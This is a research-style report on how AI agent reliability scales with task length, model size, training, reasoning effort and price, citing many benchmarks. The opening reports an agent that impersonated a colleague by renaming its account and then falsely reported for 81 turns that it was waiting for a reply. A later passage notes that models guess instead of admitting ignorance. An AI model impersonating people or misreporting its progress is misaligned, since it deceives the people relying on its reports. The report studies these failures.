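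A single early error can make a whole task fail. In one reported run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The task would have failed even if the agent had made no further errors in those 81 turns.

### A half-life for AI agents

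Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so researchers often measure their length by how long a person would take. METR did this for 170 tasks, mainly in software, and estimated each agent's 50% *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant risk of failure per minute of human work could explain the results. An agent then has a half-life *h*, like a radioactive substance, and its success rate on a task of length *t* is

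P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 99% horizon would be 51 seconds.

The measured 80% horizons were somewhat shorter than this predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the range across models at a quarter to a sixth. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted a curve with one more parameter, which allows the risk to change during the task:

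P(success) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. If *k* is 1, the risk of failure is constant, and if *k* is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, with most near 0.6, while people had 0.37. With *k* below 1, agents would do better than the half-life predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. If *k* is 0.6, a 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies a 99% horizon of three seconds. METR's curve fits the data about as well but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer, so Ord considers such horizons deeply uncertain.

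Even the falling risk may be an artefact of averaging different tasks, a possibility Ord raised in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 minutes. Average success is 72% on 10-minute tasks. A single constant risk across all tasks would reduce that to 26% on 40-minute tasks, but the average is 41%. Nearly all the successes at that length are on easy tasks, so the risk seems to fall even though it is constant within each task.

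Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't rule out a constant or rising risk of failure during a task, and uses repeated runs to test how the risk changes. If the risk is constant within each task, two successes on the same 10-minute task are exactly as likely as one success on a 20-minute task (56% in the example). Two successes are more likely than one success on the longer task if the risk rises during a task, and less likely if it falls.

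In METR's data, Zhao found no clear signs of a falling risk in any model. In the older data release, all five frontier models showed signs of a rising risk. In the newer release, however, none of the ten frontier models showed a rise when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The method assumes that separate runs of a task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A rising risk could also mean that longer tasks are harder per minute. Nobody can yet work out an agent's 99% horizon from its 50% horizon, so an operator who needs 99% reliability has to measure reliability on tasks of the length the job requires.

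### Longer tasks in practice

*Beyond pass@1* compares ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, sorted by how long a person would need to complete them. Each model tried each task three times. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded in the standard harness.

| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
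| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 66.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 84.8 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8 | 59.6 | 44.4 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 | 47.5 | 22.2 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 44.4 | 37.4 | 54.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7 | 52.5 | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 | 9.1 | 2.0 | 8.1 |

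The same four models lead throughout, and their average lead over the other six grows from 30 points on the shortest tasks to 42 on the longest. The two Qwen3 models ran with thinking switched off, which may have lowered their accuracy.

The order within those groups changes. GLM-4.5 Air comes first on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest, 16 points behind MiniMax M2.5. Mistral Small 3.2 rises from eighth to fifth and Qwen3 32B drops from fifth to seventh, but the two are only four points apart on the longest tasks, with margins of error of nine or ten points. The evidence is firmer for Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are one point apart on the shortest tasks, while Llama leads by 20 points on the longest. A buyer who tested both only on five-minute tasks would not have seen that gap.

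Most results in *Beyond pass@1* don't support its further claim that success falls faster than pⁿ because errors are correlated. If a task of 30 to 120 minutes takes four times as many steps as a short one, as the paper assumes, then under pⁿ its success rate should equal the short-task rate to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models beat that prediction, and GLM-4.5 Air fell short of it by only two points. Correlated errors would also tend to raise the share of flawless runs, as the clustering example shows.

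How long a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps it requires. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls. With partial credit for finished subtasks, the average score fell only from 0.74 on the shortest tasks to 0.71 on the longest in document processing, but from 0.90 to 0.44 in software. Giving models a notepad for storing observations raised no model's score on the two longest groups of tasks and lowered several.

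In those tasks, the whole job is known at the start. In Xu, Lu and colleagues' *LongDS-Bench* (2026), the requests arrive one at a time and build on each other, as they would for an assistant following an incident through a shift. The 68 data analyses average 33 requests each, and a request relies on results from about 11 turns earlier on average. In one analysis of the Netflix film market, request 24 is for scores as they stood at request 12, before a later adjustment.

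Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the five models, answering 48.5% of requests correctly, followed by GPT-5.4 with 43.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro came last with 32.0%. Accuracy dropped by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenths of a task. Part of that drop may come from the type of request, since models did worse when asked to revise or restore earlier work than when asked to start something new. But the largest group of errors were answers that would have been right if an earlier result they relied on had been correct. The models also took fewer steps per request as a task went on, which gave them fewer chances to catch earlier mistakes.

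Xu and colleagues cleared the program's stored results partway through, so that the model had to rebuild them from the conversation. This helped slightly on tasks that had been going badly and hurt considerably on tasks that had been going well. The small gain may be partly chance, because tasks chosen for their low scores tend to score higher on a second run even if nothing changes. The harm is a reason not to restart a monitoring model on a fixed schedule without first checking whether its account of events is right.

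### Apparent jumps in ability

The same arithmetic can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose each new version of a model halves its error rate per step, and testers score it on tasks of 20 steps with no partial credit:

| Version | Steps right | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% |
| 2 | 90% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 36% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 98.75% | 78% |

The largest gain in the middle column came between the first two versions, when whole-task success hardly changed. Someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that the first version lacked the ability and that a later one had acquired it.

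Researchers argued over this effect in 2022 and 2023. Jason Wei and colleagues, many of them at Google, described abilities as *emergent* when smaller models lacked them and larger ones had them. On some arithmetic problems, models scored near zero up to a certain size and then improved sharply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a five-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is right, the score is roughly p⁵, where p is the chance of getting each digit right. When they rescored the arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, the improvement looked gradual. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact matching could make gradual progress look like a jump.

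Even if per-digit accuracy improves gradually, the jump in whole-sum accuracy matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, as is a diagnosis that fails only at the last step. Operators can use whole-task scores to judge whether a model is usable now. Partial scores are better for judging how much a cheaper model still has to improve, because a model that completes only a third of its 20-step tasks may already be getting 95% of the steps right.

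## Whether size, training or reasoning effort makes the difference

A slightly lower error rate per step can produce much better results over a long task, so it matters where the lower rate comes from. Frontier models usually have more parameters, more training and more practice at reasoning and using tools than small models. They also tend to be newer, write more before answering and cope better with long inputs. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with a small model mixes the effects of all these differences. The most useful comparisons change one factor and hold the rest constant, and most of them involve open-weight models, because outsiders can run experiments on those.

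### Number of parameters

A model with more parameters can store more facts and rare patterns, such as the meaning of an obscure error code. This advantage shrinks in monitoring if the harness lets the model look such things up.

Larger models also seem to carry out long tasks more accurately. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the larger models in each family kept a running total correct for longer. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 family gives a rough measure of how much size helps on hard single problems. With reasoning switched on, the model with 4 billion parameters solved about 74% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and the one with 32 billion solved about 81%. The larger model had eight times the parameters and made roughly a quarter fewer errors. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Alibaba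 put the 32-billion model through its full training process and taught the smaller ones largely from the outputs of bigger models.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) tested two older Qwen models on 16 school mathematics problems. A better prompt raised the number solved by the smaller model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, from 1 to 5. Tripling the size to 1.5 billion parameters then raised the number to 8. Sixteen problems are far too few to measure either effect, but the effect of a badly formatted prompt could clearly be mistaken for the effect of a model's small size.

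Models of nearly equal size can perform very differently. In Tsegai and colleagues' test of security alerts, Qwen3.5-9B missed 4 of 54 attacks and Llama 3.1 8B missed 49 in the same harness. Llama dates from 2024 and Qwen from 2026, and the gap came from two years of better training, in some combination of data and methods.

Outsiders can't run this kind of test on closed models, whose sizes are secret, but developers sometimes say which of their models is bigger. The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, describes Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, as Anthropic's largest model at the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released eight weeks later, as mid-size. Opus scored 144.3 on the index and Sonnet 146.9. The margins of error overlap, so Sonnet may not have been better, but the larger model had no visible lead.

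### Training data and computing power

More training data exposes a model to more unusual cases, and more computing power lets developers train a bigger model or train it for longer. Both should reduce errors. Epoch AI estimates training compute as the total number of arithmetic operations, and its figures show how loosely that total tracks capability:

| Model | Release | Estimated operations | Capabilities Index |
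|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.6 |

DeepSeek-V3.2, released five months after Grok 4, matched it with about 1/120 of the computation. Epoch labels the Grok and GPT-5 estimates speculative, but even a tenfold error would leave a large difference, so compute alone can't explain the ranking. The three models also differ in data, design and training methods, so the table can't show what extra compute would have done for any one of them.

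### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts, can improve a model's accuracy without changing its size. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training its 671-billion-parameter base model this way, mainly rewarding correct final answers. The model's single-attempt success rate on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

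Much of that gain may be in consistency. Alibaba reported a similar experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 55.0% of the AIME problems on a single attempt and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 67.6% on a single attempt and still 90.0% in 64 attempts, so it could solve the same share of problems but did so more often. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that this pattern was common. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the versions without it matched or overtook them when both had many attempts.

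That is the kind of improvement a monitoring job needs. It also resembles GPT-6.1 Sol's advantage over GPT-6 Luna in diagnosing failures, which was mostly greater consistency. Reinforcement learning may explain that difference too, but nobody outside OpenAI can check without knowing how the company trained each model.

Evidence on tool use is weaker. Kaliaperumal argues that developers gain a lead in particular fields by concentrating reinforcement learning there, citing OpenAI's strength in command-line work. This is an inference from benchmark results, since no developer in the comparison released the same model with and without that training. Such gains may also be narrow. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, where the previous record was 7.8%, but it only tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 on Witness, another set of puzzles. Similarly, a model that excels on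 a public diagnosis benchmark might do no better than other models on a company's own logs.

### Distilled and compressed models

Developers can pass some of a large model's ability to a small one through *distillation*, in which the small model learns from the large one's answers. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead of distillation scored 47.0%.

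Alibaba also found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved more by learning from a larger teacher model than through reinforcement learning. It scored 74.4% in mathematics with the teacher, compared with 67.6% with reinforcement learning, and training took about a tenth of the computing time. Learning from the teacher also raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%. At least in mathematics, then, a good part of the apparent advantage of larger models comes from training, and small models can gain it by learning from a larger one. This method requires a strong teacher, so the improvement in small models depends partly on someone having paid to train a more expensive model.

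*Quantization* makes a model smaller without retraining it from scratch, by storing each parameter less precisely. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model fills 54 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits it fills about 13.5, which fits on many gaming cards. Quantization is one of the few factors that anyone can test in isolation, because the compressed and full versions are otherwise the same model. Ruikang Liu and colleagues tested it in 2025 on reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They found almost no loss of accuracy at 8 bits, or when they stored only the parameters at 4 bits and left the intermediate calculations at full precision. Harsher compression clearly reduced accuracy, especially on harder problems.

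Compressing a model can change which questions it answers correctly, even when its overall score barely changes. Abhinav Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft Research showed this in 2024, finding that the correct answers a compressed model lost were roughly offset by the ones it gained. An operator who has mapped which alerts a model handles badly would have to repeat that work after compressing the model.

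### Reasoning effort

When a model reasons before answering, it can write down intermediate results, check them and try another approach. Users can switch reasoning on or off in the same model, so the evidence for its effect is cleaner than for any other factor except compression. On AIME 2024, reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from about 25% to 74% and the 32-billion-parameter model's from about 31% to 81%. The smaller model with reasoning scored more than twice as high as the larger one without it.

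The benefit of more reasoning effort depends heavily on the task. In Łabędzki and colleagues' supply-chain analysis, GPT-5.4 had a large lead because of higher effort. But Bi and colleagues found that more effort helped far less than a stronger model did in diagnosing system failures. This may be because both of their models were already reasoning at medium effort, and going from no effort to some probably helps more than going from some to a lot.

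At the highest settings, extra reasoning effort can stop helping. Kaliaperumal cites Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 5 on Frontier-Bench, a hard test on which it scored 44.4% at extra-high effort and 43.3% at maximum. The one-point drop could be chance, but the additional reasoning produced no measurable gain.

Effort and model strength can also substitute for each other. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 in three versions (Luna, Terra and Sol, from least to most expensive), each with several effort settings. Kaliaperumal compared 15 combinations of version and effort by cost and by score on a general index. For every Terra setting, a Luna or Sol setting scored at least as high for the same cost or less.

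### Long inputs

Logs are long, and a model that loses track of what it read 50 pages ago will miss important lines. Cheap models can be much worse at keeping track of long text than their general scores suggest. GPT-5.6 Luna came out 11 weeks after GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous flagship, at a fifth of the price per word. By OpenAI's figures, which Kaliaperumal collected, Luna won 7 of 10 tests of professional and agent work. But it scored only 41.3% on MRCR, which requires a model to find one particular passage among many similar ones in a long conversation, compared with 81.5% for GPT-5.5 and 91.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

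These models differ in more than how they handle long inputs, so we can't tell from comparing them why Luna fails. The cause could be its size, its design or too little training on long texts. Whatever the cause, operators need to run Luna in a harness that gives it short, selected extracts, as the SQL agent did in Bi and colleagues' tests.

### How quickly a given score gets cheaper

Newer models benefit from every improvement at once, which is why release date predicts so much. Price data show the combined effect. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For example, a score of 75% on a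 set of doctoral-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

The cost of reaching a given score fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but 7- to 10-fold in game-based puzzles. It fell fastest, about 75-fold a year, just after a model first reached the score, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, in which case part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology.

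*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, with the price of a given level of performance falling 5- to 10-fold a year. It also finds that the cost of running frontier models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because they are bigger and reason for longer. The two trends are compatible because only the first holds performance fixed.

For many monitoring jobs, the first trend matters more. A failed connection between a shopping cart and a stock service will be no harder to diagnose next year than it is now, so a cheap model that can diagnose it well enough will remain good enough even as frontier models improve. Security is an exception, because attackers use better models too.

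OpenAI's recent releases show how quickly a cheaper model can catch up with a stronger one. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week, at the same list price, and scored four points higher on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol*, 2026). It came within a point of GPT-6 Astra and cost $0.72 a task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released at the same time, scored five points higher than its predecessor, which put the stronger tier ahead again.

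Epoch's index shows the same chase over a longer period. The figures for OpenAI's three tiers are:

| Tier | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 150.0 | 156.2 |
| Mini | 145.8 | 149.0 |
| Nano | 140.9 | 146.5 |

In seven months, the new mini model nearly matched the old flagship, and the new nano model outperformed the old mini. But the measured gap between flagship and mini grew from about 4 points to 7. The margins of error are several points wide, so the growth may not be real, but the gap didn't close.

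### How far open and small models lag

Researchers also express the gap as a delay, by finding when a closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. An undated LessWrong analysis, *how far behind are open models*, used 17 separate benchmarks, eight of which have unpublished questions. It set thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's index specialised for security skills. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* covers models that can run on a single consumer graphics card.

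| Open-weight models | Measured on | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | General index, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Best American (Amazon Ergo) | General index, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Best available | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Best available | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Best on security (GLM-5.3) | Security index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
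| Best on one gaming card | Four general measures, 2025 | 6–12 months |

Kimi and Ergo are open but very large, so only the last row of the table applies to small models. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than the figure in that row. That figure is also the oldest in the table.

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests the same thing. If open models lag about twice as far on questions their developers couldn't see as on public ones, some of their success on the public ones probably comes from training on similar material. *how far behind are open models* raises hosting problems as another possible explanation. Researchers who want to keep their questions private often run open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty installation can lower the score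 without anyone noticing. Operators who rent an open model face the same risk.

A company's own incidents resemble a private benchmark, so a lag of 8–10 months is the more cautious planning figure for an open model. A small open model may well lag further.

### Whether reliability spreads as fast as average scores

All these estimates are based on average scores. An operator who wants the same alert handled correctly every time needs to know when cheap models will become highly consistent, and that could take longer than the estimates suggest, for two reasons.

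Cheap models may reach a given pass^5 later than the same pass@1 simply because pass^5 is a stricter measure. If a model's errors are random, a pass^5 of 80% requires a pass@1 of 95.6%, because 0.956⁵ is about 0.8. Frontier models also reached that level later than they reached a pass@1 of 80%, so cheap models could lag behind them by the same amount of time on both measures. Alternatively, cheap models may remain less consistent even when their average scores have caught up, in which case the lag would be longer for reliability than for average scores.

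Some evidence favours the second possibility. In Li and colleagues' office tasks, Qwen3.8-27B beat Claude Opus 4.6 on single attempts but not on repeated success, and Kimi-K3 came close to GPT-6 Astra only on single attempts. In both cases, the open-weight model had caught up on average performance but not on consistency. However, two pairs of models on one benchmark can't establish a general rule, and Astra is unusually consistent for a frontier model.

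GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher overall than GPT-6.1 Sol, but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software projects, because it more often left out key facts. Its tendency to guess hardly changed. According to Artificial Analysis, it guessed on 55% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly, instead of admitting that it didn't know, compared with 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 59% for the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. Omitted facts and confident guesses are especially harmful in monitoring, and an operator who upgraded because of the higher overall score would not have expected either problem.

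Researchers could settle the question with the threshold method that *how far behind are open models* uses. They would need to run old and new models, frontier and small, several times each on the same tasks in the same harness. For a threshold *q*, the lag is

lag(q) = date the first small model reaches q − date the first frontier model reached q

Researchers would calculate the lag once for a pass^5 of 80% and once for a pass@1 of 95.6%. Equal lags would mean that consistency spreads as fast as average scores do. A longer lag for pass^5 would mean that small models' errors are more scattered. Some of the data already exists, because Epoch runs each model 16 times on its doctoral-level science questions and 8 or 16 times on its mathematics tests, but those tests involve no logs, tools or alerts.

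For harder work, it isn't yet possible to measure how long small models take to catch up with frontier models, because no frontier model has reached the reliability required. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the top two on its index, tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*.

### Whether "largest" is the right word

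Size helps, but it is often a poor guide to choosing a model. Larger models in a family usually do better, small ones can't store as many facts, and the leading open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more. But differences in training explain why one model with about 8 billion parameters missed 4 attacks and another missed 49. Reasoning also lets a 4-billion-parameter model beat one eight times larger that answers straight away.

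"Most capable" is a better term, but it wrongly implies a single ranking. In Kaliaperumal's figures from July and August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% on changes to large software projects and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6%, but Sol led on command-line work. The term also doesn't cover consistency, which can differ widely between models with equal scores.

The evidence suggests that reliable analysis usually requires a recent model that has been trained extensively in reasoning and is run with reasoning switched on. Frontier models nearly always meet that description, and a growing number of cheaper models do too, including some that fit on a single graphics card.

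## Where the most capable models are still unreliable

A recent model that reasons before answering can still fail in ways that its capability score doesn't reflect. Researchers had already described this problem in older models that lacked this ability. In *Nature* in 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared successive versions of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models, the strongest of which was GPT-4, on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The larger and more heavily trained versions got more answers right overall but still failed some easy questions, so answers needed checking at every level of difficulty. These versions also avoided fewer questions than earlier ones and more often gave plausible wrong answers. Later tests show that some of these weaknesses have shrunk and others haven't.

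### Twelve measures of reliability

The broadest of the later tests comes from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers must show that a system behaves predictably before anyone may use it. They turned these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
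|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Choice of actions | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether runs use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats or field names change |
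| | Wording | Accuracy kept when someone rephrases the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the model broke no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations were when they happened |

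The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average would hide the danger of a model that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%.

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve searching the web and working with files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from the customer service benchmark τ-bench, since the other 24 contained errors. Each model did every task five times, with randomness set to zero where the developer allows it. Further runs used five rephrasings of each instruction, altered data formats, and tools that failed with a probability of 20%. After each task, the model rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

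Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. This may be because τ-bench gives a model a small, fixed set of actions, while GAIA has agents use the open web, where they can go wrong in many more ways.

The dimensions also improved at different rates. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but rephrasing the instructions still made several of them perform worse, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the request can change the whole search.

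The discrimination results matter most for monitoring. A model's average confidence can match its accuracy of about 70% even if its confidence is no lower on the 30% of cases it gets wrong. An operator who sent the least confident verdicts to a person would then be sending a more or less random selection. This is roughly what would have happened with most of the models on τ-bench, where only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models' confidence helped identify some of their failures, but it was less useful for several of the newest models than for earlier ones.

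### Whether smaller models are more consistent

Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task and therefore varies more between runs.

Bi and colleagues found the opposite when models diagnosed system failures, with GPT-6.1 Sol much steadier than the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Differences between the tasks may partly explain the conflicting results. The models in their study searched a fixed set of records for one known fault, whereas models tested on GAIA use websites that can change between runs.

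The scoring may explain more of it. If p̂ is the share of a task's five runs that succeed, then

outcome consistency = average of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task gets a consistency score of 1 if the model solves it in all five runs, and also if the model fails it in all five. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. If a weak model has a 10% chance of solving any task, independently on each run, its expected score is 0.71, the same as for a model with a 90% chance. If the weak model improves to 50%, its expected score falls to 0.20. Rabanser and colleagues note that some models had higher consistency scores on GAIA's hardest tasks, probably because they failed them every time.

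*EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about land changes seen from satellites, and its results show how much this matters. Twelve models each answered 226 questions three times. The first three columns of the table count questions, and the last two are calculated from those counts.

| Model | Right three times | Right once or twice | Never right | pass@1 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
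| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 | 89% | 0.95 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 174 | 18 | 34 | 81% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 164 | 36 | 26 | 81% | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 154 | 49 | 23 | 81% | 0.81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 122 | 62 | 42 | 69% | 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 83 | 50 | 62% | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 | 40% | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 44 | 53 | 129 | 31% | 0.79 |

Qwen 3.7 Flash has a higher consistency score than Kimi K2.5, although Kimi got nearly three times as many questions right on every attempt. Qwen's score is higher because repeated wrong answers count as consistent, and Qwen was wrong three times in a row on more than half of the test, so a reader who compared only consistency scores would choose the wrong model.

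Comparing the three models with a pass@1 of 81% is more informative, because accuracy can't explain their differences in consistency. GPT-6 Astra gave mixed results on 18 questions, Gemini 3 Flash on 36 and DeepSeek Flash on 49. DeepSeek solved more questions at least once than Astra did (203 against 192), but it was less consistent. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) found a similar result in a smaller test. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in one group of engineering problems in all three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them every time, even though the two models' first-run scores were too close to tell apart.

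Recent evidence therefore favours the weak form of the frontier claim, at least on tasks with fixed data. It doesn't overturn the Princeton finding on open-ended web research, which nobody tried to repeat in these newer tests. Even on fixed data, the leading models are more consistent on some types of question than others. The top six in *EarthRecord* gave mixed results on 4.6% of the questions that a model could answer by computing from recorded variables, and on 13.7% of those that involved mapping.

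### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Two current models with the same accuracy can behave very differently, and only one of them may be safe to run unmonitored. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence every time. But they argue against relying on accuracy gains alone to make models reliable, because current models are far from always right on realistic tasks and testers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

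With a pass@1 of 90%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 59%, if errors are spread evenly across tasks, to 90%, if the same tasks always fail. With a pass@1 of 99%, the range shrinks to between 95% and 99%. The objection therefore holds mainly for tasks that models have nearly mastered. It also depends on the test covering the conditions of the job. A model can score almost perfectly on a benchmark's original wording and do much worse when someone rewords the request.

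*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), contains 544 questions that most people would find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. According to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon.

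Small error rates can produce that fall. If four answers are independent and each has a 97% chance of being right, all four will be right only 89% of the time. But most people would expect a model that can prove theorems to count mugs correctly every time, and an operator may well skip testing on cases that look this easy.

Reliability varies much more across all models than the gap between the top models suggests. Kelly and colleagues compared 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including each company's cheaper ones. Given several chances, each model succeeded on at least 98.5% of the families, but their consistent scores ranged from 92.4% down to 18.6%. On these tasks, the cheaper models were nearly as capable as the others but much less reliable.

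The researchers kept an initial question only if at least one of five models, all older than the current leaders, had got it wrong in four tries. The scores therefore overstate how often a model fails ordinary easy questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. A monitor that reads logs instead of screenshots of dashboards would avoid most of those failures.

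### Correct conclusions from incomplete work

Many jobs require a set of checks as well as a conclusion. The gap between the two is widest in a medical test. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KlinikeBench*, had about 35 clinicians write 333 cases, each with a patient played by a language model. The model under test questions the patient, orders examinations and records a diagnosis, with a limit of 32 turns. It passes only if all of the following are true:

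- the diagnosis is right
- it used every required tool, typically five
- it respected every limit on its actions
- it asked about every required topic, typically four

The researchers ran 31 models once on every case. The table shows seven of the models. The last column is the average share of required topics that a model raised, and the other columns are shares of cases.

| Model | Passed everything | Correct diagnosis | All required tools | Topics raised |
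|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.4% | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.8% | 90.7% | 49.8% | 84.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.3% | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 23.4% | 77.2% | 48.7% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.9% | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9% | 18.0% | 9.3% | 81.3% |
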